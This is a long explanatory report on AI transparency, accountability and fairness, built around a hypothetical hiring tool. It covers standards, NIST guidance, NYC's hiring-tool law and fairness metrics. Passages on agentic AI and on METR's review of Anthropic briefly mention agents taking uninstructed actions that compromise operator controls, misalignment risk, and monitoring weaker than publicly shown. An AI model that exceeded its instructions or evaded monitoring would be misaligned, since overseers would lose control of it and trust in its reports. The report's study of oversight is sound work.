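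*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) illustrates the danger with a CV-screening system that Amazon abandoned. The system had learned from ten years of mostly male hires to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". According to the paper, an explanation method would have attributed the scores to neutral-looking features such as technical skills and university rankings, hiding the role of gender. The paper supports this claim with no experiment, and the claim is too sweeping. A tester could have exposed the problem by deleting "women's" from a few hundred CVs and scoring them again, but only if they had thought to try that word.

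### A catalogue and a scale

Two standards with different purposes deal specifically with transparency. One, ISO/IEC 12792 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*), published in November 2025, catalogues the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. It defines transparency as the property that stakeholders *receive* relevant information about a system. That is more demanding than NIST's "available", which an employer could satisfy with a paragraph deep in its privacy policy.

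The catalogue has four levels. The context level covers society and the environment, including labour practices. At the system level, the vendor would describe what the tool is for, which uses are ruled out and where it fails, so a warning about two-column CVs belongs here. The model level includes dependence on other models, so the vendor would disclose here that the tool runs on another company's language model. The dataset level covers the data's origin, biases and preparation. A vendor that goes through the list will at least notice what it has left out. But a taxonomy only sorts information, so the employer cannot use it to judge whether the vendor has disclosed enough. ISO/IEC sells the text for 181 Swiss francs, which few applicants will pay.

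IEEE 7001, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a scale. It sets out levels of transparency for each of several audiences, ranging from minimally acceptable to stringent, as IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* puts it. Its drafters wanted something that an assessor could test, so each level names a feature that a system either has or lacks. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, give simplified versions of two of the scales, written for robots:

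| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves | A recording of its surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and actions |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The log follows a standard format and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if … ?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
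| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels are cumulative for investigators but not for users, so a designer can offer users the interactive guide without the manual. The other audiences are safety certifiers, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the general public. The rejected applicant doesn't fit well into any of these audiences. The tool's user is the recruiter, who would get the answer to "why did you just do that?" As a member of the public, the applicant would learn at level 1 that she was dealing with an automated system, and higher levels would add warnings and information about the data it collects. If she sued, she would get more information through her lawyer.

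A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one audience, so the vendor could supply a user manual, claim compliance and tell applicants nothing. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want a statement of the level reached for every audience, with evidence. A buyer should ask for that statement and for the vendor's definition of "explainable". IEEE 7001 uses the word to mean how far non-experts can access a system's decision-making, whereas NIST uses it to mean an account of the mechanism, whoever the reader is.

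### What the applicant, the employer and an auditor would receive

NIST's Playbook, the voluntary companion to its framework, comes closer to the applicant's situation. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on testing, suggests trying out explanations on "decision subjects", the people about whom a system helps to decide, as well as on operators and managers. If the employer and the vendor followed the chapter's suggestions on transparency and explanation in full, and sent applicants the results, three people might receive the following:

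| | What happened | How | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | That a tool scored her, and who made the decision | The kinds of information that the tool uses | The main reasons for her score, and how to correct an error |
| Employer | Every score, override and complaint | The vendor's documentation and test results | What a score says about a candidate, and what it doesn't |
| Auditor | Full logs, with the original CVs and the extracted text | Scoring rules, model versions and data provenance, in confidence | The explanations, with tests of whether they are true |

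Much of the chapter concerns things that staff can count. NIST suggests keeping statistics on complaints, including how long the organisation takes to respond and what kind of response it gives. The employer already has some of these. Of the 420 applicants who asked for a reason, 70 (17%) got a useful one. NIST also suggests counting how often people override the system, which is harder to interpret. If recruiters overrode only six scores in a year, the tool might be excellent, or the recruiters might have stopped checking its scores. Someone would have to reread a sample of the applications to find out.

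The chapter also suggests testing explanations for fidelity, meaning whether they match what the system does. Suppose the vendor's explanation of a low score is "too little experience". A tester could add five years of experience to the CV and score it again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation was wrong. The employer could repeat this for 200 rejected CVs, track the percentage of explanations that pass, and complain to the vendor if it is low.

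NIST recommends that organisations, where possible, use models that need no separate explanation, such as decision trees or simple weighted sums. If a hiring tool gives 10 points for each year of experience and 20 for a relevant degree, the calculation explains the score, and an applicant can check it on paper. But such a tool cannot judge a paragraph about the applicant's last project, and NIST acknowledges that organisations may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

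The auditor's cell in the middle of the table is the least realistic. The vendor can provide its scoring rules but cannot describe data it has never seen. The Playbook includes the question of how an organisation will ensure explainability when a third party built the AI, but leaves the answer to the organisation.

### What model developers withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to policies on misuse. The average was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

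Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports results. This matters to anyone choosing a model by its test scores, because a model may do well on questions it has already seen. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

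The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and part of the drop since then comes from changes in the index. The researchers replaced many indicators, made others stricter, and added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But some of the decline comes from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74% to 30%.

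Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, doesn't guarantee much disclosure either. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish theirs and scored 32 and 26 on the index. Anyone can download and test their models, but can't learn where the training data came from. The most transparent companies mainly sell to businesses, possibly because business customers ask more questions. That is mildly encouraging for the vendor in the hiring case. The vendor might also get information under contract, which the index would miss because it measures public disclosure.

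### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Recent experiments give little support to the idea that showing recruiters the reasons for a score makes them better at noticing when it is wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income, or whether a student would pass a course. Each person judged 20 cases using predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not detectably change people's accuracy, but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only the prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that reliance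 on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones.

The task resembles CV screening, since people had to guess an outcome from a few facts about a stranger. GPT-4o is old, but Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough that they expect much the same pattern. But if a model were right 95% of the time, trusting it more would usually help, and the harm would fall on the few people it got wrong.

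Explanations did somewhat better in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where they improved "appropriate reliance", a measure that rises when people follow correct advice and override incorrect advice. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell the two apart.

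Daish and colleagues report the most hopeful-sounding result on unfairness. They had 48 people decide whether to parole fictional candidates without help, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy for black and for white candidates fell from 27 percentage points without help to 17 with AI and 11 with the chart. The paper concludes that the explanations made decisions fairer.

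The unequal numbers of decisions offer a simpler explanation for the reported improvement. Participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with AI and 32 with the chart, and a gap between two small samples tends to shrink as the samples grow, just as the share of heads usually strays further from half in ten coin tosses than in a thousand. If completely unbiased participants got each case right with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, the average gap would be about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. This drop would account for most of the reported improvement, even with no bias to remove. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found the effect of the unequal numbers to be non-significant, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The charts were also randomly generated, so participants could not have used them to detect a real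 bias in the advice.

All three experiments tested people who make decisions or predictions about others, not the people affected, who often know something the decision-maker doesn't. If a hiring tool wrongly bases its assessment on "two years of relevant experience", a recruiter who reads this has no reason to doubt it, but the applicant would see the error at once. The case for giving her the reason is therefore stronger than these results suggest, at least for factual errors. If the tool had read her CV correctly but undervalued a career break, she would find it harder to prove the assessment wrong.

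### Whether disclosure reduces harm

Disclosure can prevent harm only if somebody receives the information, understands it, notices a problem and gets it fixed. Some cases are lost at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose the employer sends accurate reasons to all 12 applicants whose CVs the tool misread. If half of them read the message closely, half of those recognise the error, half of those object and recruiters take half of the objections seriously, fewer than one person a year benefits. An auditor who compared the original CVs with the extracted text could find all 12 errors.

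Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known version of this objection in their 2018 paper *Seeing without Knowing*. They argued that exposing a problem achieves little if those who see it lack the power to make anyone fix it, and that an organisation that feels no shame can carry on as before. They added that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding it, and that an organisation can bury what matters under a mass of other disclosures. The applicant is in a weak position on all these counts. She cannot choose a different screening tool, and if every employer in her field uses the same one, she can hardly avoid it by applying elsewhere.

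The objection holds for notices. A notice such as "we use AI to assess applications" gives an applicant nothing to act on, though it may protect the employer from accusations of secrecy. The objection is weaker against disclosure that comes with a right to human review, or that goes to someone with authority over the vendor. Disclosure alone does not settle who is accountable for a failure once it is known.

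Disclosure also creates risks. Hackers could steal the logs that an auditor needs, which accumulate 12,000 CVs a year. If a vendor publishes its scoring rules, competitors can use them and applicants will tailor their CVs to them. Winfield and colleagues note that secrecy is often a first line of defence in security, and NIST tells organisations to consider the need to protect proprietary information. ISO/IEC 12792 now has a clause on constraints on disclosure, which was missing from ISO/IEC's draft *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024).

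Most of these drawbacks depend on who gets the information. The applicant needs the reasons for her own score, which reveal little about anyone else and only a small part of the vendor's rules. The auditor needs far more but can sign a confidentiality agreement. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse an audit, though it is a good reason not to publish everything. The public then has to trust the auditor, which is easier if the vendor does not choose and pay the auditor.

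The strongest argument for transparency is that it makes other risks easier to detect. NIST says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is, especially as it changes over time. The employer could estimate that the tool misread a quarter of two-column CVs only because someone could compare the CVs with the tool's reading of them. If the employer had seen only the scores, those 150 people a year would have looked like weak candidates.

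## Accountability and the risk that no one answers

The applicant whose CV the tool misread learns that it credited her with two years of experience instead of seven, and she complains. The recruiter replies that he followed the employer's rule and interviewed nobody with a score below 60. The head of recruitment says the score came from the vendor. The vendor says another company's language model rated the CV, and that company says it never advertised the model for hiring. All these replies may be true, but none of them brings her closer to an interview.

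### Answering to someone

The Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a regulator or a manager, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Anyone who calls a company accountable should be able to say to whom, for what, and what happens if its answer is poor. "The vendor is accountable for the tool" leaves out the forum and the consequences, which matter most to the applicant.

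In its framework's passage on accountability, NIST says that trustworthy AI depends on accountability, that accountability presupposes transparency, and that people seeking accountability should consider the role of each party. The passage does not specify whom those parties should answer to.

"Responsibility" is the usual synonym for accountability, but the word also covers several other relations. The head of recruitment has responsibility for a task, because that person is listed in the risk register as the owner of the unexplained rejections problem. The software that extracts text from CVs has causal responsibility for the applicant's low score, but it cannot justify its conduct to anyone. Legal liability means being subject to a court's orders, such as an order to pay damages. A party can be liable even if it neither did the task nor caused the error, as when an employer has to pay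 for what its staff did at work.

Liability often leads to accountability, because a trial forces the defendant to explain itself. But many lawsuits end in a settlement, and a company that settles confidentially pays without explaining anything. Liability can also extend further up the supply chain than a complaint does. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley to sue the vendor Workday over his claim that its software had screened him out of more than a hundred jobs. The judge accepted that a vendor could count as an employer's agent under discrimination law. If other courts agree, vendors will find it harder to refer every complaint to their customers.

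### Many hands, learning machines and scapegoats

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find one who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996, and it fits the hiring case well. Suppose the language model handles two-column text badly and the vendor never tested that layout. The employer discovered the problem, converted the CVs to plain text and accepted that one in fifty would still go wrong. The recruiter did not open the applicant's CV. If the model's developer, the vendor, the employer or the recruiter had acted differently, the applicant might have had her interview, but none of them did anything that looks very bad in isolation.

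NIST says that deciding whether AI is the right tool for a purpose is "the joint responsibility of all AI actors." This is reasonable as a moral claim, but dividing the work this way lets each party assume that another has checked.

Andreas Matthias, also a philosopher, raised a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally blame the operator for what a machine does if the operator understands and controls it, and the manufacturer if the machine is defective. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, until neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control it. Blaming either would then be unfair, and there is nobody else to blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

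A better example of this gap than the misread CV would be a model that marks down applicants who mention chess, for reasons nobody could have foreseen and nobody can now find. The vendor could have found the CV fault with an afternoon's testing. Even with the chess model, the gap is narrower than it looks. The employer could not have predicted that particular mistake, but it knew that a model nobody fully understands would make some strange ones, and it chose to use such a model on 12,000 people a year. It can therefore answer for that choice and for whether it had adequate safeguards.

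Blaming the employer for the particular error may be unfair, but under Bovens's definition the employer must still explain and justify its own conduct, including its decision to buy the tool, the tests it ran and the errors it decided to accept. A risk register helps because it can show who accepted 12 misread CVs a year, and why.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on human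 error and paid less attention to the systems that had confused the operators and pilots.

The recruiter in the hiring case could easily end up in this position. Suppose the employer's policy says that a human makes every final decision, and recruiters have 58 hours a year to review 10,500 rejections. That leaves about 20 seconds for each, too little time to compare a CV with the tool's reading of it. The employer can then blame the recruiter for a bad rejection, even though the applicant never got a second opinion. An auditor could check whether the review is real by timing it and asking what happens to recruiters who often overrule the score.

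### What the frameworks require

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 contain a good deal of machinery for accountability. The table sorts it by who gets to ask the questions.

| Measure | Where it appears | Who can question whom |
|---|---|---|
| Documented roles and lines of authority | NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 | Managers question staff |
| Records of decisions and logs of system events | NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 | Anyone to whom the organisation shows them |
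| Internal audit and management review | ISO/IEC 42001 | Internal auditors question departments, and top management reviews the results |
| A channel for staff to report concerns | ISO/IEC 42001 | Staff question management |
| A channel for outsiders to report problems | NIST, which adds appeals, and ISO/IEC 42001 | Applicants question the employer |
| An agreed division of duties with suppliers and customers | ISO/IEC 42001 | The employer questions the vendor |
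| Certification | Optional, against ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside certifier questions the organisation |

Named roles, records and internal audits make people answerable only to others inside the organisation. These measures are still worth having, because an employer that never recorded who approved the tool cannot properly account for it to anyone. But internal auditors work for the company they examine, and the senior executives who take responsibility for AI risk under NIST's framework report only to the board.

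An applicant can use the channel for complaints and appeals, but the employer decides whether she was right. The employer has more leverage over the vendor than the applicant has over the employer, because it can withhold payment or buy a different tool. But it has most reason to question the vendor about failures that cost the employer money, and the loss of a good applicant who never got an interview does not appear in its accounts.

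Several of these measures also give the organisation discretion. NIST calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who did not build the system "and/or" independent assessors, so a colleague from another department is enough. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation omit a control in the standard's catalogue if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability. The vendor and the employer might both exclude the channel for outside reports, the vendor arguing that applicants should contact the employer and the employer arguing that the vendor understands the tool.

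### What a certificate attests

A certifier's external auditors read documents, interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether the management system meets the standard. If they find a major failure, such as no internal audit, the company must correct it before it gets the certificate. For a minor failure, a credible plan to correct it is usually enough. The certifier can later suspend or withdraw the certificate, which would hurt a vendor whose customers insist on one.

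The certificate shows that the management system conformed to ISO/IEC 42001 within a stated scope, which is easy to overlook. A vendor with five products could certify only the part of the business that makes one of them and put the logo on its home page. An employer that wants to rely on the certificate should read the scope and ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor left out.

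ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for certifiers, requires them to use people who understand AI, not just paperwork, and to allow enough time for the audit, based on factors such as the organisation's size and the complexity of its systems. It builds on a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids certifiers to act as consultants on the management systems they certify. Under both standards, the vendor still chooses and pays the certifier, and normally receives the detailed findings in confidence. In Bovens's terms, the certifier is a forum to which the vendor answers, but the applicant never hears what the certifier asked or how the vendor replied.

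### When the system acts for itself

Accountability is harder to arrange for AI agents because they carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Suppose the vendor's next product reads the CVs, emails the rejections and books the interviews through another company's scheduling agent. The recruiter would then take no part in most decisions. The employer, the vendor and the model's developer already blame one another, and the scheduling company would be a fourth party to the dispute.

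Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and holds that people and organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, divide duties among the people who approve, build, secure and use it, and settle by contract what outside suppliers must do. They should also set checkpoints at which a human has to approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse. The framework warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much and recommends checking whether human oversight works.

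A checkpoint before each of the hiring agent's rejections would produce 10,500 requests for approval a year, and the person clicking "approve" every 20 seconds would again be Elish's crumple zone. Fewer checkpoints with more time for each would probably catch more errors. The employer could have a recruiter read 300 rejected applications properly and stop the agent if too many of the rejections were wrong.

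American agencies have concentrated on AI agents that exceed their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. These three involve outsiders, unlike most measures in the older frameworks. However, the document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. If an agent followed its instructions and wrongly rejected 150 people, that would not count as a control incident.

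NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents drew more than 400 participants and included an hour-long panel on roles and responsibilities in the era of AI agents. The resulting report appeared in November. The bulletin that announced it, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the tasks for future work. The hiring case involves these same parties, so an employer will have to negotiate the division of duties itself.

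### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, tries to ensure outside scrutiny of automated hiring tools. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

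Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some used no such tool and others could argue that the law did not cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output decides the matter, outweighs every other criterion or overrides a human conclusion. An employer that interviews nobody who scores below 60 would be covered, but one whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several could conclude that it was exempt, and it would not have to tell anyone. A missing report may mean a violation, an exemption or no tool at all, and an outsider cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null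 compliance". An employer whose audit found bias also has a strong motive to claim an exemption, since rejected applicants could use the published figures in court.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have investigated. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported in an audit that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three out of four never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

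Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because candidates learn about the tool from the notice. If an employer breaks the law by sending no notice, the person most likely to complain doesn't know the tool was used. The law provides for an auditor, a regulator and fines, but it lets employers decide in private whether they are subject to any of them.

### The safety policies of AI companies

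The companies that develop the most advanced models, at the top of the supply chain, write their own risk frameworks. Twelve have published policies on catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. These policies would not help a rejected job applicant, but they show what companies promise when the companies choose the wording.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and who inside the company makes decisions and carries out checks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came first with 34%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

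Companies received some of their lowest marks for internal accountability. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies got 0% for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the policies work better as internal tools than for holding companies to account, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

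Companies could object to the marking scheme, which comes from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit. A young field will naturally do badly against the standards of nuclear power. The scores also measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues responded to the charge that they ask too much by calculating the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best performer on every criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median.

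Vague wording matters more now that laws refer to these policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish them, with fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. The fines give companies a reason to promise less, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop training under stated conditions.

Companies can also rewrite their own commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that a fixed rule would have become outdated, but Anthropic both made the commitment and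 decided when to end it.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic invites outsiders to criticise its risk assessments. Its August 2026 report raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk that AI systems act on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument on misalignment into eight numbered claims, which makes it easier to criticise in detail. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the report assesses whether Claude is dangerous.

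METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, supplied a human review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

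The terms of the review favoured Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who face a possible veto may soften their criticism in advance, but there is little sign of that in a review this critical.

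METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop it from releasing a model, so it has to rely on persuasion and publicity, which sometimes work. In May, METR (2026) found that the previous risk report's section on the danger of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

Its position has since improved. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic began to give six METR evaluators roughly the access an employee has and gave up its right to veto their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

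Amodei had compared the plan to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before the access began. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, which would disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges's main objection was that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can impose penalties. This objection is the most serious because better access does not answer it.

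The new access led to a November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was withheld but cannot judge whether it supports the conclusions. METR says much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

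## Fairness and the risk of unfair outcomes

An employer could explain every score and answer every complaint, yet still reject good applicants from one group more often than from another. NIST calls the quality that should prevent this "fair, with harmful bias managed". It says that fairness includes concerns for equality and equity, and that standards of fairness are hard to define because they vary between cultures and applications. NIST may drop the word "equity" in the revision, since the White House has told it to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. Managing bias is the more practical part of the phrase, because staff can look for bias, count it and reduce it.

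NIST acknowledges that a system can remain unfair after its developers have dealt with its harmful biases. Its predictions may be roughly balanced between groups, but people with disabilities may be unable to use it, or it may make existing disparities worse. For example, a hiring tool that passed equal shares of men and women would still be unfair to a blind applicant who could not use its upload page.

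### Where bias comes from

NIST's main background document on AI bias, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), sorts it into three categories: systemic, statistical and computational, and human.

Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, which can favour some groups even if nobody involved is prejudiced. If the employer asks for five years of unbroken experience, the tool will mark down people who took time off for childcare, most of whom are women. Statistical and computational bias often comes from data that do not represent the people a system will assess. If the vendor tuned its scoring rules on graduates' CVs, the tool may give inaccurate scores to applicants who learned the trade as apprentices. Human bias is systematic error in how people think. A recruiter who sees a low score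 before opening a CV may read the CV looking for faults.

The remedies also differ. More CVs from apprentices would help the tool judge apprentices, but would not remove the demand for unbroken experience, which the tool applies as the employer intended. Schwartz and colleagues criticise organisations for defaulting to technical fixes and overlooking the other sources of bias. They are also sceptical of awareness training, because knowing about a bias does not give people control over it. Having recruiters read the CV before they see the score would probably work better than telling them to be careful.

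### The ISO/IEC documents on bias

The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) uses "bias" neutrally, to mean any systematic difference in how a system treats people, groups or objects. A hiring tool that favours experienced programmers for a programming job is biased in this sense, and it would not be useful otherwise. Only "unwanted" bias needs treatment, so someone has to decide which differences are unwanted.

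ISO/IEC declines to define fairness because it considers the concept too dependent on social and ethical context. Two examples in the document show why it distinguishes bias from fairness. A university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them, but it can still be fair. A policy of rejecting every candidate contains no bias, yet qualified candidates would rightly object to it as unfair.

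A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791, October 2024), covers how to treat bias. According to its final draft, an organisation must set testable acceptance criteria before it evaluates the system and justify them in writing. It must identify the groups at risk and test the data, the model and the complete system for each group. If the system works less well for one group, the organisation must tell the people concerned and explain the difference.

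A hiring tool that never sees applicants' ethnicity can still discriminate, because it can use a postcode, a school or a gap in employment as a proxy. Many employers prefer not to record ethnicity, hoping to prevent discrimination, but without the data they cannot detect it. If the training data do not show who belongs to a group at risk, the draft therefore tells organisations to add that information as separate metadata where they can, so that they can check the data for each group. Its example is a credit-rating system that is not trained on applicants' gender, although its developers record gender alongside the data to test for bias.

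Most treatments in TS 12791 are for whoever trains the model. Developers can rebalance the training data, or train the model to reduce both its errors and the gap between groups. A vendor that rents another company's language model can do little of this. The draft's suggestions for ready-made models include further training on an organisation's own data, filters on the output, written instructions to avoid stereotypes, and a way for users to complain.

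### One tool, several measurements

A fairness metric measures how a system's results differ between groups. To illustrate the main ones, suppose the employer relaxes its cut-off so that the tool rejects only the weakest applicants and passes 8,000 of the 12,000 on to recruiters. Suppose also, for now, that we know which applicants would do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 3,000 |
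| Suitable for the job | 7,200 (80%) | 1,800 (60%) |
| Passed by the tool | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| Passed and suitable | 5,760 | 1,440 |
| Passed but unsuitable | 640 | 160 |

ISO/IEC defines the first four metrics below. Predictive parity comes from the research literature.

| Metric | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants who pass | 71.1% | 53.3% |
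| Equal opportunity | Share of suitable applicants who pass | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | Share of unsuitable applicants who pass | 35.6% | 13.3% |
| Equalised odds | Both of the shares used in equal opportunity and predictive equality | 80% and 35.6% | 80% and 13.3% |
| Predictive parity | Share of those passed who are suitable | 90% | 90% |

The vendor and a critic can both make true claims about how the same tool treats the same 12,000 people. The vendor can advertise that suitable applicants are equally likely to pass in both groups, and that a pass means the same thing in both. The critic can reply that applicants from group B pass only three-quarters as often as those from group A, and that unsuitable applicants from group A are nearly three times as likely to pass as those from group B.

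American employment law makes a similar comparison. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish disparate treatment, treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a group. Under the four-fifths rule, from 1978 federal guidelines, agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 53.3 to 71.1, or 0.75, so the tool fails. Failing does not make the tool illegal, because the employer can still defend it by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

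The rule is crude because it ignores sample size. If an employer passes five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio of 0.6 violates the rule, even though the difference could easily be due to chance. Pass rates of 50% and 48% in two very large groups give a ratio of 0.96, which easily satisfies the rule, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must also show that the difference is large enough to matter in practice.

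The rule may soon be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, which probably contain the rule. Rescinding them would not repeal the ban on disparate impact itself, which is in the Civil Rights Act.

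### Why the metrics conflict

The vendor cannot remove the disagreement by building a cleverer tool, and a little algebra shows why. For any group, let *p* be the share of applicants who are suitable (the base rate), *t* the share of suitable applicants who pass, *f* the share of unsuitable applicants who pass, and *v* the share of those passed who are suitable. Suitable people who pass make up *tp* of the group, and unsuitable people who pass make up *f*(1 − *p*). Therefore

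*v* = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

and, solving for *f*,

*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

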